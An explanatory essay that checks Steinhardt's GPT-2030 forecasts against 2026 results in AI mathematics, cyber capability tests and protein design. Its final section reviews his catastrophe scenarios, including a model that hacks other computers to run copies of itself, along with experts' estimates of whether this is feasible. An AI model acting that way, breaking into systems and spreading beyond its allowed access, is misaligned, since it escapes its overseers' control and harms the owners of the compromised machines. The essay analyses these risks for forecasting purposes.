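Olympiad problems are written for school students, but Steinhardt expected GPT-2030 to be better than most professional mathematicians at proving well-posed theorems, meaning statements precise enough that one can set out to prove them. In a footnote, he proposed giving GPT-2030 and the mathematics faculty of the University of California, San Diego five random theorems from the *Electronic Journal of Combinatorics*. GPT-2030 passes if it proves a larger fraction than the median professor and is faster than the median on those it proves. Steinhardt gave it a 50% chance of passing.

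That is less confident than the rest of the post, which says that GPT-2030 will "likely" be superhuman at mathematics.

Most mathematics professors do not work on combinatorics. Given five research theorems from that field, the median professor may well prove one or none, so a model could meet the first condition by proving two. The condition on time could be harder to meet, because if only the department's few specialists prove a theorem, the model's time can be compared only with theirs. Steinhardt did not say how to handle a theorem that nobody on the faculty proves.

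Five theorems are also very few. Suppose the median professor proves two of them, so that the model needs at least three. If it proves each theorem independently with probability $p$, its chance is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

For $p = 0.4$, which makes the model no better than the professor on average, this is 32%. For $p = 0.6$ it is 68%, so a clearly better model would still fail almost a third of the time.

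The theorems would have to be newer than the model's training data, because otherwise the model might remember the proofs. Even then, the test leaves out the work of coming up with theorems, since a theorem from a journal is a statement that somebody has already found worth proving and managed to prove.

No one appears to have run this test, but two benchmarks are similar. *LemmaBench* (2026) draws its problems from mathematicians' recent work and can replace them as needed, which addresses the problem of models memorizing answers. *IMProofBench* (2025) uses problems written and reviewed by professional mathematicians, and GPT-5.4 completely solved 49% of them. Neither benchmark compares the models with a mathematics department.

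The most demanding of these tests comes from First Proof, a nonprofit that asks mathematicians for problems they have solved but not yet published. For its third round, First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) specified proofs of at most 12 pages, one attempt per problem and about 30 expert referees, who did not know which system had written which answer. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. First Proof (2026) reported these results in October:

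- GPT-6 Astra, working alone, solved 7 of the 10 problems at a total cost of $36.
- ProofCouncil, academic software that calls GPT-6 Astra and other models many times, solved 9 for $1,888.
- The one system built on a model that anyone can download, Kimi K3, solved none.

GPT-6 Astra and ProofCouncil each solved two more problems than in the previous round. This may overstate their progress, since *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that both the problems and the scoring had changed.

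The problems came from fields as far apart as topology and statistics, and few mathematicians could solve seven of them in a day. A 2026 model would therefore probably pass Steinhardt's test. The main evidence against this is a comparison in *Stable Menus of Public Goods* (2026), in which researchers gave a language model a problem that a first-year doctoral student had worked on. The model made no progress in two of three attempts and gave an apparently wrong proof in the third, so the researchers judged it slightly less effective than the student. The comparison, made in June 2026, involved one problem and one student, and the researchers called the student's advantage fragile.

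### Why checking matters for training and delegation

In the post's summary, Steinhardt went further than in the footnote, writing that GPT-2030 "could automate almost all mathematics research". Besides the model's skill, his reasons were that mathematics needs no slow experiments and that "we know when a theorem has been proved."

A checker supplies the training signal that reinforcement learning needs. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, can check every step of a proof automatically. Nobody has to read the model's attempts, so developers can run as many as they can pay for.

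The same checker lets people hand over work to a model that usually fails. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. With $p = 0.05$ and $n = 50$, that is 92%. The checker discards the failed attempts, so a mathematician doesn't have to search 50 convincing-looking proofs for the two or three that work. First Proof's expert referees had no such help and could lose an afternoon to a bad proof, which is why the third round gave wrong answers negative scores.

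The proof checker Lean checks only that a proof establishes the statement someone typed in. A person still has to check that the statement is the one they meant. Software has the same problem, because a program can pass every test and still do something its users don't want. Contest judges decide in advance what counts as a correct solution, but companies have to rely on code review.

### The proofs of 2026

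In May 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, an old problem about how often the same distance can occur between points in the plane. By August it had ten more results on long-standing problems, which it presented in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026). In October it released 372 results at once.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes how that last batch was produced. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and counted 63% of the 372 results as full solutions, or about 6% of everything the model tried. Each result took roughly three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which the paper describes as normal for research mathematics. A 6% success rate would be far too low if someone had to read every answer carefully,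 but 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, which a computer can check.

The solve rate falls when somebody else picks the problems. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 open problems, based on interest and difficulty, from the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%) in Lean. Professional mathematicians had also failed to solve these problems, so a model could score low here and still be better than most mathematicians.

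The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The hypothesis, conjectured in 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that governs the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude, and in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Mowshowitz quoted his account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The communities around Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions in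 *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

People contributed less to a result of 2 December on the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space (roughly, every well-behaved linear transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space) maps some closed subspace other than the zero subspace and the whole space into itself. An internal Anthropic model constructed an operator that maps no such subspace into itself. The blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) that Anthropic's researchers had confirmed the argument and that proof checkers had accepted a formal version. The paper presenting the result is five pages long and names Claude as its author.

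Both results far exceed the footnote's standard of a median professor working on journal theorems. But mathematicians can learn something from a five-page argument in an afternoon, while nobody will read 17 million lines in full.

On 11 September 2026, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, often called the Nobel Prize of mathematics, issued a joint declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Terence Tao and the other signatories accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark. They argued that solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Mathematicians value a hard problem partly for the ideas people develop while working on it, and they may get fewer of those ideas if a company delivers the answer first.

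If the medallists are right, Steinhardt's argument for automating "almost all" research applies to only part of research. A computer can check that a theorem has been proved, but not whether it was worth proving or whether the proof explains anything. Models are noticeably weaker at the parts a computer can't check. In First Proof's October round, referees found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, and a third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative scores for how they explained the mathematics. In January, the blog Planned Obsolescence gave AI a 20% chance of writing, from scratch, a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue by the end of 2026. By August the blog described this forecast as beaten "in spirit" but left it officially undecided, because several people doubted that a model could explain its own discovery well enough to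 write the paper.

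## Hacking and protein engineering, where the evidence was thinner

Unlike coding and mathematics, hacking had no benchmark trend that Steinhardt could extend, and his paragraph on it contains no numbers at all. He gave three reasons across the post:

- Hacking should improve as general coding ability improves.
- Models can search large codebases for flaws on a larger scale than people can, and more conscientiously.
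- It is easy to check whether an attack has worked. A model could therefore practise on open-source software, whose code anyone can download, and become very good before it touched anybody else's system.

For hacking, Steinhardt's only example was that people had already used ChatGPT to produce polymorphic malware, which keeps changing its own code so that antivirus programs don't recognise it. He wrote that experts typically consider this an advanced capability. Two readers on LessWrong disagreed. One had written such malware as a university project and didn't think it was that advanced. The other followed Steinhardt's link and found a design for malware that relied on ChatGPT, rather than a difficult program that ChatGPT had written. A person could have done ChatGPT's part, so the gain was in scale rather than skill. Steinhardt thanked both and removed the link from his blog, though the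 sentence stayed in the LessWrong copy.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a late-2019 survey that asked machine-learning researchers when AI would reach various milestones. One was a fully autonomous system beating the best human team in the finals of DEF CON Capture the Flag, often called the world cup of hacking, while the humans made no substantial use of AI. The combined answers gave a 25% chance by late 2024, 50% by late 2027 and 75% by the autumn of 2031, which implies roughly a two-in-three chance by the start of 2030. The survey took place more than three years before Steinhardt's post, and its milestone is a stricter standard than the one he set.

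These dates are uncertain because only 37 people answered the question and their answers depended a lot on its wording. Researchers asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance gave a median of five years, or 2024. Those asked for the probability ten years ahead gave a median of 50%, which points to 2029.

Zhang and colleagues also asked when a machine-learning system would find a serious flaw in widely used software by reading its code. The median answer was October 2024. On 1 November 2024, Google announced that its Big Sleep agent had found an exploitable flaw in a development version of SQLite, one of the most widely used databases.

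### The cyber tests of 2026

Forecasters now have a trend for hacking ability, which Steinhardt lacked. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures time horizons for cybersecurity tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Horizons would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. The next models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did better than projected.

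The institute thinks much of this skill is a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy rather than of training for cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Steinhardt predicted this in his first argument. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to solve a task that could take a human expert about 12 hours. That is about 70 times human speed, although on a single task.

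For a more realistic test, the AI Security Institute builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to break into. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute found that Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

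By December the institute had a much harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A model with a true success rate of only 78% would still have a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs, but even that rate would be a large change since April.

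The test conditions helped the models in three ways:

- The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make a model refuse such work.
- No security team was watching the network.
- A mistake in the setup gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended.

The missing safeguards affect who can use the skill, but not whether the model has it. The other two conditions make the result weaker evidence of skill. A model that nobody is watching doesn't have to avoid detection, as a real intruder does.

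Another outside test gave a more mixed result. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol at finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. This may be chance, or the ratings may not match what is difficult for models. Neither model solved an elite challenge, and GPT-6 Astra had no success against fully hardened targets.

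The two tests measure different things, which matters for OpenAI's decision to rate GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from only a general goal. The institute's result supports the rating on the second criterion. Irregular's result suggests that the model has not mastered the hardest real systems, although SecurityWeek reports that it found two previously unknown flaws on its own in OpenAI's testing.

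The tests suggest that the best models of 2026 already beat typical security professionals at many well-defined tasks. If "superhuman" means better than the best human teams against defended systems, the claim is still open.

### Do better models help attackers or defenders?

Steinhardt expected GPT-2030 to be able to attack large numbers of targets at once. A LessWrong commenter replied that hacking, unlike mathematics, involves an opponent, and that defenders could use the same model to find and repair flaws first. The commenter thought an attacker who spent 100 hours on a system its owner had spent 10 hours securing might succeed, but that the attacker's chances would be much worse with 100,000 hours against the owner's 1,000.

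This sounds wrong at first, because the attacker's advantage in hours has grown from tenfold to a hundredfold. A simple model shows why it can be right. Suppose a program has one flaw, and anyone who searches for it finds it at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The owner searches for $D$ hours and repairs the flaw if it turns up, and then the attacker searches for $A$ hours. The attacker's chance of success is

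$$e^{-\lambda D}\left(1 - e^{-\lambda A}\right)$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, the smaller effort gives the attacker a 57% chance and the larger effort gives about a 0.005% chance. Once both sides search thoroughly, who searches first matters most.

Other commenters took this further, arguing that defenders could eventually reach formally verified software, which is mathematically proven to meet its specification, while attackers have no comparable end point. They also argued that, unless progress was very sudden, the newest model would be attacking software that its predecessor had already checked.

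The objections were mostly about what happens after somebody finds a flaw. Many people run outdated software, and some manufacturers have no process for updating products such as routers. In the model above, if a share $u$ of users never installs the fix, the attacker can still break into at least that share of systems, however long the owner searched for flaws. One commenter recalled that even large companies took years to remove MD5, an insecure method of fingerprinting data, from their products. Another said that modern software depends on so much outside code that there may be far more to secure than the commenter who gave the hours had assumed. Even if software were verified, attackers could still manipulate the people who control it, though experimenting on people would take more resources than experimenting on programs.

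By mid-November 2026, security researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025, the technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck credited most of the increase to AI. But the share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws also roughly doubled, from fewer than 700 to around 1,400.

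That doesn't necessarily mean twice as many attacks. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were releasing patches at record rates in September, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks.

Repairs are slower than discoveries. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. VulnCheck counted 217 that the ledger marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4% of the total were therefore marked as fixed. Some of the reports may have been recent, and the ledger may have missed some repairs, but thousands of open reports are a lot of work for maintainers, many of whom are volunteers.

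Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in September that AI favours attackers because defenders can't yet use it as freely. Martin reports that Chismon began with a maxim from the security researcher Halvar Flake, that all offensive problems are technical ones. A better model helps directly with a technical problem, but a defender may also need a budget, a manager's approval and a night when the system can be offline. In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to AI that can uncover longstanding weaknesses. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the agency told organisations after the Zero Energy result to reassess their resilience now.

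In 2023, one commenter suggested giving defenders access to new models first. Developers can do this only until someone publishes a comparable model for anyone to download. Such open models trail the best closed ones in cyber skills by four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. If that gap held, a downloadable model could match the December result by about July 2027. But the AI Security Institute cautions that its measurements don't predict whether open models will repeat the big jumps of 2026.

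The best example of AI helping defenders involves HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that would resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Cryptographers usually measure strength in bits, so halving a strength of 128 bits would cut the attacker's work from about $2^{128}$ steps to $2^{64}$. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026).

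The model found something that the reviewers had missed, which is the clearest sign of superhuman skill in this area, but it is only one success and a person was involved. Defenders fared well mainly because nobody had deployed HAWK. If it had been in use, withdrawing it would have meant replacing it in every product that relied on it.

### Protein engineering

Steinhardt was more cautious about protein engineering, saying only that GPT-2030 would "potentially" be superhuman at it. His example was a model "trained multimodally" on data like that behind AlphaFold and AlphaZero, which would have to learn from protein data as well as text. He thought developers had a commercial reason to train such a model, since biologists would like one that can explain a protein in words and edit it on request.

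Steinhardt's evidence was that AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for proteins, already had superhuman abilities in protein engineering, which isn't quite right. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what it does. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. It is far better at this than any unaided person, and it can replace months of laboratory work. Protein engineers usually start instead with what they want a protein to do, such as attach to a particular virus, and need to find a sequence that will do it.

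Designers can use AlphaFold to check whether a proposed sequence is likely to fold as intended, and some tools adjust a sequence until the shape AlphaFold predicts fits the target. But a model that predicts protein structures well won't necessarily design them well, so AlphaFold's success was weaker evidence than Steinhardt made it sound. By November 2023 he was using the more accurate phrase "superhuman understanding of some aspects of proteins".

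General-purpose models have since begun to design proteins. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 models could do this by reasoning and writing code. The models designed binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding for all five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026). Specialised biology models helped to supply the sequences and choose which candidates to test.

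An 11% success rate is good by the standards of a few years ago, but specialised tools had already done better:

- Watson and colleagues (2023), in *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion*, reported that 19% of their designs bound, also across five targets. This was roughly a hundred times the rate of their earlier method, which relied on physics-based software and expert judgment.
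- Pacesa and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft*, reported success rates from 10% to 100% depending on the target, with an average of about 46%. BindCraft is one of the tools that run AlphaFold in reverse.

These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because some targets are much easier than others and laboratories differ in what they count as binding. Still, they give no reason to think GPT-6.2 designs binders better than a human expert using the best tools. It probably does better than experts did with the older software. Beating an expert with no software would mean very little, since nobody designs proteins that way.

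Protein engineering also involves more than binding. A useful drug has to bind tightly to the right target, not affect other proteins, survive in the body and not harm the patient. Protein engineers also design enzymes, which have to speed up a chemical reaction as well as bind a molecule. On this evidence, general-purpose models are not yet superhuman at protein engineering. Steinhardt was right to hedge, although his forecast still has three years to run.

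Progress may be slower in protein engineering than in hacking because results take longer to check. A computer can test an attack on open-source software in seconds, but researchers have to make a protein and measure it in a laboratory to find out whether it binds.

### The catastrophe scenarios of November 2023

Five months after the forecast, Steinhardt's *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives* described four ways that AI could cause a catastrophe. He imagined a system called "GPT2030++" with GPT-2030's abilities, including superhuman hacking and protein design, plus human-level planning, decision-making and understanding of the world. For each scenario, he estimated a 3% to 20% chance that something like it was possible.

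Two of the four scenarios depend on hacking. In one, a model that keeps seeking more information breaks into other computers to run more copies of itself. In the other, a government's cyberattack spreads far beyond its target and disables much of the world's digital infrastructure. In the third scenario, terrorists use a stolen protein model to develop a virus. In the fourth, companies compete by making their AI systems more and more ruthless.

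Steinhardt then asked experts whether the details would work. A computer security researcher was very unsure how many machines an attack could take over. Security had improved since the fastest-spreading worms, so infecting a large fraction of all computers might now be impossible, though a strong enough attacker might still manage it.

Computer systems engineers saw a more concrete problem. A large model doesn't fit on an ordinary computer, so many hacked machines would have to work together over slow connections. They estimated that this would waste about 99.9% of the computing power. By Steinhardt's figures, one copy running at human speed needs about $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, so 2,500 copies need

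$$2{,}500 \times 4 \times 10^{14} = 10^{18}$$

With a thousandfold loss, the model would have to take over machines that could perform $10^{21}$ operations a second, about a tenth of Steinhardt's estimate of the world's total computing power. One engineer added that each copy might need a second or more to produce a token, while Steinhardt assumed that people think at about four tokens a second. A model that should have been five times as fast as a person would then be at most a quarter as fast. The engineers found it more plausible that a model would break into smaller data centres, which have suitable hardware.

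The two biologists Steinhardt consulted thought the virus scenario might be possible but leaned towards thinking that exact version was infeasible. Even someone with an excellent understanding of proteins would struggle without the repeated tests on people that drug developers normally rely on. Steinhardt noted that laboratories able to do such work had taken years to build their equipment and practical knowledge. However, the biologists thought other routes could more plausibly lead to a virus that killed between 1% and 10% of the world's population, though they were very uncertain.

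Steinhardt wrote that hacking and bioweapons were harder than he had expected, which moderately lowered his estimate of the chance of catastrophe. He had not changed his forecast of the skills themselves. The difficulties were with hardware, laboratories and experiments, and a more skilled model doesn't automatically have access to these. He still ranked the runaway cyberattack as one of the two most plausible scenarios, along with economic competition, and the virus as the least plausible.
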